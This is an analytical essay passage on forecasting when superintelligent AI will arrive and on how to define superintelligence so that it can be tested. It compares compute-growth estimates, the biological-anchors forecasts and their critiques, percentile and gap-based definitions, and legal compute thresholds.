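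The multiple is a poor guide to the size of any of these changes. If *Agreements Have a Clock* is right, 10,000 times the compute makes research 100 times faster at a given level of AI. A project in which that speed-up applied to 90 per cent of the work would go about nine times faster overall, so the multiple overstates the change by a factor of about a thousand. Between chimpanzee and human brains, a multiple of three understated the change by at least as much.

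## Deriving a date from a multiple

A multiple doesn't come with a date. To get one, a forecaster also needs the year in which a machine equals the reference human and the rate at which it improves afterwards. If that rate is constant, the wait from equality to the multiple is

years = log(multiple) ÷ log(yearly growth).

### The growth of effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computation:

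1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

They round this down to 10 times a year, so reaching 10,000 times takes exactly four years. They also cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, and warn that the true total could be much larger or smaller.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to 10,000 times | Years to a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 23 | 51 |
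| Hardware and spending | About 4 times | 6.6 | 15 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 6.1 | 14 |
| All three, rounded down | 10 times | 4 | 9 |
| All three, with the higher figure for algorithms | 22.5 times | 3 | 6.7 |

The size of the multiple has little effect on the date. At tenfold annual growth, 1,000 times and 10,000 times are one year apart, so Son's slip from one to the other moved his date by a year at most. Errors in estimates of the brain's computing power also have little effect. Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000, which shifts the date by 4 years at tenfold annual growth and by 6.6 years at fourfold.

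The growth rate matters more, and it is unlikely to stay constant. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and multiplies that by 2.5 every year will spend $390 billion four years from now. Ten years from now it would need about $95 trillion, nearly the world's annual output. Spending growth therefore has to slow eventually, though Genewein and colleagues point out that improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

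Algorithmic progress is also hard to express as one number, because the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task and a hard one. Two forecasters can therefore agree on chip counts and spending but still disagree about how much effective compute exists.

AI that speeds up AI research would instead raise the growth rate. Suppose the first doubling of effective compute takes a year and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Reaching 10,000 times the starting level then takes 7.5 years instead of 13.3, and the formula, an example of hyperbolic growth, gives infinity at ten years. Nothing physical grows to infinity, so growth must slow at some point, but Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where that point is.

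### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) reviews this forecast through an invented conversation between himself and earlier forecasters. He credits Moravec with nearly getting the hardware right and dates a supercomputer of that speed to 2008. Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

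The Moravec character in the dialogue argues that even a thousandfold error would move his date by only ten years. At the growth rate he assumed, that is correct for an error in his estimate of the brain's computing power. But his larger mistake was assuming that researchers would know how to turn a fast enough computer into a mind, and adjusting the brain estimate would not have corrected that.

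Kurzweil was too optimistic about the hardware. In 2001 he forecast that in 2023 $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which was then his estimate for one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in late 2022, does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic and about eight times that in the low-precision arithmetic that AI often uses. Per $1,000, that is 50 to 400 times less than he predicted.

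He also forecast that by 2049 the same money would buy ten billion times a brain's computing power. That requires growth of 2.4 times a year for 26 years. At the 1.5 times a year that Genewein and colleagues report for hardware, the same increase would take 57 years, until 2080.

Yudkowsky describes questioning Kurzweil about this forecast at a talk in about 2004. He asked why, if computers match human minds in the 2020s, hardware would then keep improving at its old pace for decades, when machines thinking thousands of times faster than people could work on it. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of the machines' research. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as a law of nature, when it had been the product of human engineers' work. In the essay, he also mentions a failed forecast he made as a teenager in 1999, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that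 improves itself beyond human control.

### Biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI" rather than superintelligence or even AGI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she explains that this means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She made this measurable by requiring economic growth to become ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

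Cotra's main improvement on Moravec was to count the computation needed to train a mind as well as to run one. She used several "biological anchors", each a guess at the training compute based on something in nature. The simplest is the amount a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOPs.

GPT-4's training probably used about twenty times as much computation, and economic growth didn't change. Her highest estimate, more than 10^40 FLOPs, is for the computation done by all the animal brains that have ever lived, on the theory that researchers might have to repeat evolution's search.

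Between these anchors, Cotra placed networks about as large as a brain, trained as AI companies train them today. The computation needed for training depends on how long a network has to run before its performance can be scored. If that takes an hour instead of a second, each example needs 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and estimated when somebody could afford the computation required.

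*Biological Anchors*, an article in Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports that Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her median as 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones.

Her median now looks too late to most people in the field, mainly because of her forecast for algorithms rather than the strange anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she came close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She started from a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system because she expected a narrow benchmark to be easier to improve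 on. Her final estimate was that efficiency would grow by about 30 per cent a year, while later data gave about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 14 and the second by 59,000.

Cotra's inputs together implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. If transformative AI required a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, it would arrive in 2041 or 2042 at the first rate and in about 2032 at the second. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

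Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023 to include AI that helps with research. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put newer data into Davidson's version, which moved its date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. The other change, Crox's estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, moved it to 2032 on its own. He based that estimate on suggestive evidence and judgement, so roughly half of the correction comes from a guess about the starting point. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches current expectations, which is weak support for the model because those expectations could also be wrong.

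Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, had already revised her forecast to a 35 per cent chance by 2036 and 50 per cent by 2040, so her median moved 12 years closer in two years. The first reason she listed was that she had lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could then automate the rest. For example, if humans would need ten more years to build a scientist-AI and an earlier AI speeds that work up tenfold, the scientist-AI would arrive only a year after the earlier one.

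Another of Cotra's revisions shows how starting from the brain can give strange results. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a training budget was a smaller model trained on more data. This made good models cheaper to train, but Cotra counted it as a reason for later dates because her method fixed the model at about the size of a brain, and a model that size now seemed to need more data. A commenter objected that a cheaper way to build AI should make the date earlier. The commenter was right unless AI needs a network of that size.

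### Can a brain tell us when AI will arrive?

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. The amount required falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the available computing power meets it, but nobody can plot how the requirement falls.

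Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would have predicted AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

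He is confident that a mind could run on much less computation than a brain uses. A fast processor can do the work of many slow parts running side by side, but the reverse isn't true when each step depends on the last. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, and he doubts that evolution made the brain's "software" any less wasteful.

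In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the calculation. Karnofsky treats it as a "soft upper bound". Once somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, AGI should arrive by that route or a cheaper one, and a clever discovery would only bring it sooner. Cotra used her median as a rough central estimate, because other problems, such as a lack of data or slow safety testing, could cause delays.

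An upper bound is useful only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it did, suspecting that a much larger version of GPT-3 would soon stop improving. The evidence since 2021 favours Karnofsky on this point. Companies have kept improving systems descended from GPT-3, although they have added new kinds of training. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, since he expected AI well before 2050.

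They also disagreed about the record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that AI is always thirty years away. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2020 Cotra's median was about thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away and that some colleagues who had read the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He also defended Moravec, arguing that most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere in sight, so if it arrives in the 2030s, Moravec's guess of about 2010 will have been much closer than theirs.

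Even if Karnofsky is right, his bound applies only to human-level AI. A brain-sized network is a plausible upper limit on what a human-level mind requires, because human brains exist. There is no mind 10,000 times as intelligent from which to calculate a similar limit.

### How wide is the human range?

The wait between human-level AI and superintelligence depends partly on how much humans differ in intelligence. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence on a scale running from a village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he thinks the two men would be almost at the same point, since they have the same brain structures and nearly the same genes. If so, AI would spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it very quickly.

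AI Impacts tested this idea by working out how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to top professional | About 21 years |
| Finding diabetic eye disease in photographs | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
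| Naming the objects in ImageNet photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These histories are strong evidence against a tiny human range, at least for performance at single tasks. Nearly identical human brains can still perform very differently, as two cars of the same model do when one has a faulty engine. People also differ in how much they have practiced. A chess champion has studied the game for decades and a beginner has not, so part of the 49 years reflects the value of study, which Yudkowsky's scale leaves out.

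The number of years also depends on how fast computers were improving. If hardware performance grows 1.5 times a year, it increases by a factor of about 10^8.6 in 49 years. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, found in 2013 that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in several fields, including chess. If both are counted, chess programs needed between 10^13 and 10^17 times the effective compute to cross the human range. At today's growth of tenfold a year, that would take 13 to 17 years.

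Language models have crossed parts of the range much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at four out of ten for mathematics and GPT-5 (2025) at ten, the level of a well-educated adult. About a year later, Genewein and colleagues listed AI-written proofs on research problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so progress there has probably been faster than in most fields.

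The width of the human range matters most when "human-level" means an average adult. A machine at that level still has to pass the best humans before it meets most definitions of superintelligence, and the chess record suggests this could take a decade or more. If "human-level" means matching the top expert in every field, the machine has crossed the range by definition, and the remaining wait depends on how far above the experts it has to go.

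Forecasters who expect AI to do its own research predict much shorter waits. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises Davidson's estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. In Crox's version, the effective compute of the largest models grows by a factor of about 10^10 in the two years around full automation, which is more than the low estimate of chess hardware's growth over 49 years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives two forecasters' median waits from the full automation of coding to superintelligence as about one and two years.

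Chess programs improved without human-level AI doing the research, so their history may be a poor guide to a world that has human-level AI. But the short waits rest on assumptions about a stage that nobody has yet observed. A wait of one year requires AI research to speed up greatly and bottlenecks in experiments and chip production to matter little.

### What today's forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the earliest dates. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

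The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), derives a date from a multiple in the open. The quantity is "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now and will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. He assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

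That gives May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there would move the date to spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees found an average uplift of 4 in April, which would make the date earlier, but people may overestimate how much their tools help them.

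Other forecasters ask about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has separate questions about a weak and a stronger form of general AI.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
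|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would give up its human software engineers before its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
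| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The definitions explain only part of the gap of more than twenty years between the dates. Kokotajlo and the institute's experts also disagree about how fast AI is improving, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. The experts' median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. They gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the median implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Kokotajlo's group instead assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

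Comparing forecasts from the same people better isolates the effect of the definition. Metaculus's two questions attract similar crowds, and the median for the harder one is four years later. The definition alone changes Cotra's probabilities for 2026 by a factor of four. According to a summary of her post on Planned Obsolescence, her forecasts include a 10 per cent chance of nearly full automation of AI research, 5 per cent for AI that beats the top human experts, and 2.5 per cent for AI that could sustain itself without people.

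None of the events in the table is superintelligence, but AI Futures does forecast it. The documentation of its model defines ASI as a machine that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition needs a scale on which differences can be compared, but not a true zero for intelligence. However, it makes the date depend on the width of the human range. If the best humans are far ahead of the median professional, as in chess, the machine must improve a lot after passing the best human to meet the definition. If Yudkowsky is right that the range is tiny, it could meet the definition soon after passing the best human.

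## Writing a definition that can be judged met

Most alternatives to a bare multiple require the machine to outperform certain people at certain tasks. Judging whether a machine meets such a definition requires knowing which people, which tasks, how large the margin must be, and how often the machine can fall short and still qualify. Published definitions usually specify one or two of these points and leave the others open.

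### Levels by percentile

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided AGI into five levels by comparing a machine's performance with people's. At the lowest level, as METR summarises the scheme, the machine matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks. The next three levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. At the highest, "Superhuman", the machine outperforms 100 per cent of skilled people. A machine has to meet a level's standard at most tasks, and one that meets the highest is an ASI. "Skilled" means having the skill the task requires, so a machine that translates from French is compared with people who know French.

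These levels need only an ordinal scale, because a percentile is a rank. A referee can test the middle levels by sampling. If the machine beats 300 randomly chosen translators, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one translator in a hundred is better. The top level is much harder to establish, because showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million is better would take about three million contestants. In chess, the referee can avoid sampling by having the machine play the world champion, but nobody knows who the world's best translator is.

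The ranking also depends on what tools the people have, so a definition has to specify the tools as well as the people. If the translators may consult the machine, they can copy its answers and never do worse than it does. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first and letting it do the work.

The top level covers a huge range. A chess engine slightly better than the world champion and one that never loses to a human both outperform 100 per cent of players. The scheme is therefore of little use for setting the stepwise limits that Altman and Brockman want.

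No person is an expert in law, surgery and topology at once, so Genewein and colleagues think a machine as good as an expert in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence, even if it were better than the experts in none. Morris and colleagues would rank such a machine no higher than its percentile in each field.

### Beating everyone at nearly everything

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but the paragraph of context below it describes the goal of AI companies as superintelligence that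 can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A machine that narrowly beats every human at 60 per cent of tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

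"Essentially all" is the harder phrase to apply. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made this objection to the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks", comparing it to a forecast of when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light. Compared with reaching 98 per cent of that speed, reaching 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more energy, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes about five times as much. Similarly, the last few tasks could take AI developers longer than all the others.

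"All humans" is ambiguous too, since it could mean each human separately or everybody working together. A machine might write a better encyclopaedia article than any individual could and still produce a worse encyclopaedia than Wikipedia's volunteers have.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft's AI division, describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going "far beyond" it. He doesn't say how far, so two judges could still disagree about whether a machine that outperformed humans at every task was superintelligent.

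Wordings like these become testable once somebody fills in the numbers. For example, superintelligence could mean that a machine wins at least 90 per cent of blind comparisons with the ten best available specialists on at least 190 of 200 tasks. The judges would only have to choose the better of two pieces of work, so an ordinal scale is enough. If a referee draws the tasks after the company has handed over the machine, the company can't train it for them. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but people could argue about them before the test instead of after the result.

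Some definitions list properties instead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use everything a person working remotely can, such as text, video and the internet. "Smarter" is no clearer here than in Son's claim, but Amodei gives clearer examples, including proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult programs from scratch. A proof is either valid or not, and AI has already written some proofs on research problems. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI project that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which comes close to writing a difficult program from scratch. The novels are harder to judge because critics could disagree for years about whether they are extremely good.

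### Wording in law

A law against developing superintelligence has the added difficulty that it must apply before there is a superintelligence to test, so somebody must decide which unfinished projects would lead to one.

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by counting computation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, and a 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10^26. FLOPs have a true zero, and a developer can calculate the total before training starts. But these thresholds identify models that deserve attention, and a model can exceed them without being superintelligent, as GPT-4 probably did with the European one in 2023. The thresholds also go out of date, because if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after four years a developer needs only about 10^24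 FLOPs to match a model that took 10^26, which is well under both limits.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" by three conditions. The AI must work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. An AI that people could easily modify to meet these conditions also counts.

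"Match or exceed" is a much lower standard than the signatories' "significantly outperform all humans", and in this respect it is even lower than some definitions of AGI. METR notes that OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only equalled people at most work could therefore meet the senators' second condition for superintelligence without being AGI by OpenAI's definition. A low standard makes sense for a safety law, which should apply early, but a company whose system met it could truthfully advertise a superintelligence.

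METR also mentions definitions by economic effect, such as $100 billion in profit. Money is on a ratio scale, and an accountant can check the figure. But a company could earn that much by selling a mediocre system to enough customers, or fail to earn it with a brilliant system because competitors sell similar ones for less.

### Beating an organisation

A definition can put superintelligence clearly above the human level by comparing the machine with many experts at once. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* places superintelligence above the combined intelligence of large groups of top human experts. It uses "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" for general-purpose AI at lower levels. This leaves unclear how many experts a group includes and how their intelligence combines.

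Genewein and colleagues define ASI in more detail, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system also finishes in a tenth of the time or less, and can do this in virtually all domains of human activity.

If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the experts put in 200,000 years of work, and the machine has one year to do better. That equals the yearly labour of 200,000 experts, so the test implies a larger multiple than Son's. But this multiple measures labour rather than intelligence, and anyone can see how it is derived.

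The other details close loopholes. Setting the comparison in 2010 keeps the standard from rising as people get better tools, and prevents the experts from building an ASI themselves. The human result is the best that one person or a group of any suitable size could achieve. Otherwise, a machine could win at novel-writing just because all 20,000 people had to write their novel together. The machine may consist of millions of copies, so nobody has to decide where one mind ends and another begins.

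A machine can pass this kind of test in one field. By 2021, biologists had determined the structures of roughly 180,000 proteins and related molecules in half a century of laboratory work. By 2022, DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million protein structures, though some are unreliable. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold as an ASI, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

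Nobody can run the full test, because it would require sending 20,000 experts back to 2010. A referee could approximate it with problems that large research fields have worked on for a decade without success. If a machine solved most of them within a year, it would probably pass. But the referee would have to choose problems that have solutions, and nobody knows in advance which do. She could also train a machine only on texts written before a certain date and see whether it makes the discoveries that came later. That would be expensive, and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer.

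The time limit is a problem for slow experiments, because even a machine that picked exactly the right drug to test could not finish a five-year trial in six months. The measurement scale does not cause this problem, since years are on a ratio scale and the quality of the results needs only an ordinal one. Either the test needs a rule that excludes waiting time, or "virtually all" has to leave out a large part of medicine.

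Genewein and colleagues considered another version, "human obsolescence", in which a machine would be an ASI if it did almost as well alone as with a large group of humans. This test is elegant because a referee would only have to check whether adding people improved the result, without measuring how far the machine is ahead of people.

They rejected it partly because it may set a much higher standard, and evidence from chess supports this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but in a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, teams of both still beat strong engines playing alone. People could therefore still improve on a computer's play at least eight years after Deep Blue's win.

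Their other reason was that the name suggests people would have no role left, although somebody would still have to direct an ASI towards results people find worthwhile. The referee could allow for this by letting people state what they want at the start of both versions of the contest.

### Margins that measure certainty

Some authors try to make "significantly outperform" precise with statistics. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations in 1964 by how much energy they use, and Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks AI systems in a similar way from level 0 to level 5. Level 5 is superintelligence. Its reference humans are teams of experts who do the same tasks with the same budget. For each family of tasks, such as programming, Chojecki calculates

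margin = average lead ÷ (spread of the leads ÷ √number of tasks),

where a lead is the machine's score on one task minus the experts' score, and the spread is the standard deviation of the leads. He suggests a margin of 2 as the threshold.

The formula divides one difference by another, so it works on an interval scale. But a larger margin is mainly evidence that the lead is real, not that it is large. Suppose a machine leads by an average of 1 point out of 100, with a spread of 10. On 25 tasks its margin is 0.5 and it fails. On 400 tasks its margin is 2 and it passes, and on 10,000 tasks its margin is 10. The machine is equally good each time, so anyone can certify a slightly superhuman machine by making the test longer.

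Dividing the average lead by the spread alone would solve this, because the result would be 0.1 for any number of tasks. A referee could then set a high minimum for this ratio to test the size of the lead, and keep Chojecki's margin as a check against luck.

His rule for exceptions is also confusing. One condition requires the machine to clear the margin in 95 per cent of task families, and another requires it to do so in all of them. Chojecki acknowledges that the second makes the first redundant and says he keeps the first as a reminder. But in his proof that a lower-level system will eventually reach level 5, he requires only 95 per cent. A machine with one serious weakness would meet that standard but fail the stricter condition.

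The proof is weaker than it sounds because Chojecki assumes that every margin below the threshold keeps growing at some minimum rate until it reaches the threshold. That assumption is most of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

Level 5 has several more conditions, including that the machine's rate of self-improvement doesn't fall in most task families and that it regularly adds new tools. Under this definition, a machine that surpassed every expert at everything but never changed would not be superintelligent. These conditions may help detect an intelligence explosion, but few people use "superintelligence" this way. The reference group may also be the best existing automated systems instead of people, in which case passing would not show that the machine was superhuman.

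### Speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to measure how fast a system learns instead of what it can do. They argue that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They think OpenAI's definition of AGI can't be assessed because a tester would need an ever-growing list of tasks. Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks humans can't do.

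The reference human is whoever is best at each task, and the measure is how fast the system acquires new skills. Time has a true zero, so "learns 10,000 times faster" is a meaningful claim, but the multiple depends on whether learning is measured in time or in amount of practice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero program, starting with only the rules of chess, surpassed the best existing engine after about four hours. A person who becomes a grandmaster in ten years takes about 22,000 times as long. But AlphaZero played roughly 20 million games in that time, while a person who plays ten games a day for ten years plays 36,500. Measured in games, AlphaZero learned more than 500 times more slowly. A referee who counted hours would have judged a machine "10,000 times" better than a human in 2017, at least at learning chess.

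Goldfeder and colleagues do not avoid the long list of tasks either, because "any task" is as hard to check as "most economically valuable work". A tester could randomly sample tasks the system hasn't seen, but could do the same for a definition based on performance. Goldfeder and colleagues also explicitly leave others to debate which tasks outside the human range are useful.

Their approach does fit some jobs better. An employer whose products change every month may care more about how quickly a system learns the new ones than about its score on the old ones.

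### Multiples of a gap

A gap definition keeps a number but applies it to a difference between minds. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defined "AI++", his term for superintelligence, as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the mouse with a person. Its ASI has to lead the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional, in virtually all mental work. "2x greater" could mean either two or three times as large, but a formula in the group's notes shows that it means two. The threshold is therefore

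threshold = best human + 2 × (best human − median professional).

This definition needs only an interval scale because it compares differences between scores. Subtracting one score from another removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing one difference by another removes the arbitrary unit. A machine that meets "twice the gap" on one version of the scale therefore meets it on every version, whereas meeting "twice the score" can depend on where zero is set.

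Elo ratings show how this works. If the best chess player has a rating of 2,800 and the reference player has 1,500, the gap is 1,300 and the threshold is

2,800 + 2 × 1,300 = 5,400.

If the chess federations added 1,000 points to every rating, the threshold would become 6,400, and exactly the same machines would meet it.

The weakness is the choice of the reference player. The median of everyone who plays in tournaments might be 1,500, but the median of people who make a living from chess might be 2,400. With 2,400, the threshold is

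2,800 + 2 × 400 = 3,600.

The best chess engines are rated around 3,600, although they mostly play each other, so their ratings are not strictly comparable with human ones. Superintelligence at chess roughly exists already if the definition uses one reference player, but is 1,800 points away if it uses the other.

A rating of 5,400 may even be impossible to reach. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that Elo has a ceiling, because a player who already makes nearly the best possible moves cannot improve much. Suppose a flawless player would win nine games in ten against a 3,600 engine and draw the tenth. Its score of 95 per cent would correspond to a rating of about 4,100. No machine could then meet the 5,400 standard for superintelligence at chess.

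Because professions differ in size and quality, the AI Futures Project tries to standardize the reference group. It defines the "median professional" as the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, were professionally trained in the task. This is fairer across tasks, but nobody has trained all those people in chess or surgery, so their median has to be estimated. In chess, every 100 points of uncertainty about the median rating creates 200 points of uncertainty about the threshold. A median of 2,000 would put the threshold at 4,400, and a median of 2,200 would put it at 4,000.

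Most mental abilities have no Elo rating, so the group proposes to measure gaps in standard deviations, calculated from ranks as in IQ testing. If the best human is one in a million, she is 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would have to be three times as far above it, at about 14.3 standard deviations, a level that roughly one person in 10^46 would reach. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived. The group suggests imagining samples from parallel Earths, but a referee has data from only one Earth and would have to extrapolate.

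Another Astral Codex Ten commenter points out that one could fit a normal curve to people's swimming speeds and place a ship far outside it. That works because a ship's speed in metres per second doesn't depend on how it ranks among swimmers. Where a similar measure exists for mental work, a gap definition still works only if people have agreed which differences are equal. Suppose the median programmer produces 1 unit of useful software a month and the best produces 100. Counted in units, the gap is 99, and an ASI must exceed the best programmer by twice that, which puts the threshold at 298. If every tenfold increase in output counts as an equal step instead, the best programmer is two steps ahead of the median and an ASI must be four steps beyond her, at a million units a month. The second threshold is 10,000 times the best human's output, while the first is only about three times.

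Chalmers's version is harder to apply because it needs a scale that includes mice. A mouse cannot take a mathematics test. It can run a maze, but mazes are a poor measure of how far ahead a great mathematician is. The AI Futures Project's comparison at least involves people who could take the same test.

The group also gives a number for "virtually all". If somebody brought the ASI to the present day and gave it a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, outperforming the best human by the required margin. This answers the reader's objection to the word "virtually", though a referee would still have to count the jobs.

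### One system under every definition

Suppose a company presents an AI system called Juno. A panel has divided mental work into 20 kinds, each of which makes up 5 per cent of remote jobs, and rates people and machines at each kind on a scale like Elo's. The median professional is always at 2,000 and the best human at 2,800. Juno's profile is jagged:

- It scores 4,500 at 12 kinds of work, including mathematics and programming. Within a year, many copies of it can outdo 20,000 experts who have ten years for the same work.
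- It scores 3,300 at seven kinds. It beats every individual there but not a large organisation, and people who work with it still improve its results.
- It scores 1,700 at the last kind, building on lessons from earlier projects, because it learns nothing after its training ends.

Juno can use everything a remote worker can. It runs at 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 brains by Carlsmith's middle estimate.

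| Definition | Reference human | Scale needed | Is Juno superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10,000 times smarter" | Often unclear | Ratio | Yes by computing power, no if the multiple has to hold for every ability |
| Morris and colleagues | Every skilled adult | Ordinal | Yes |
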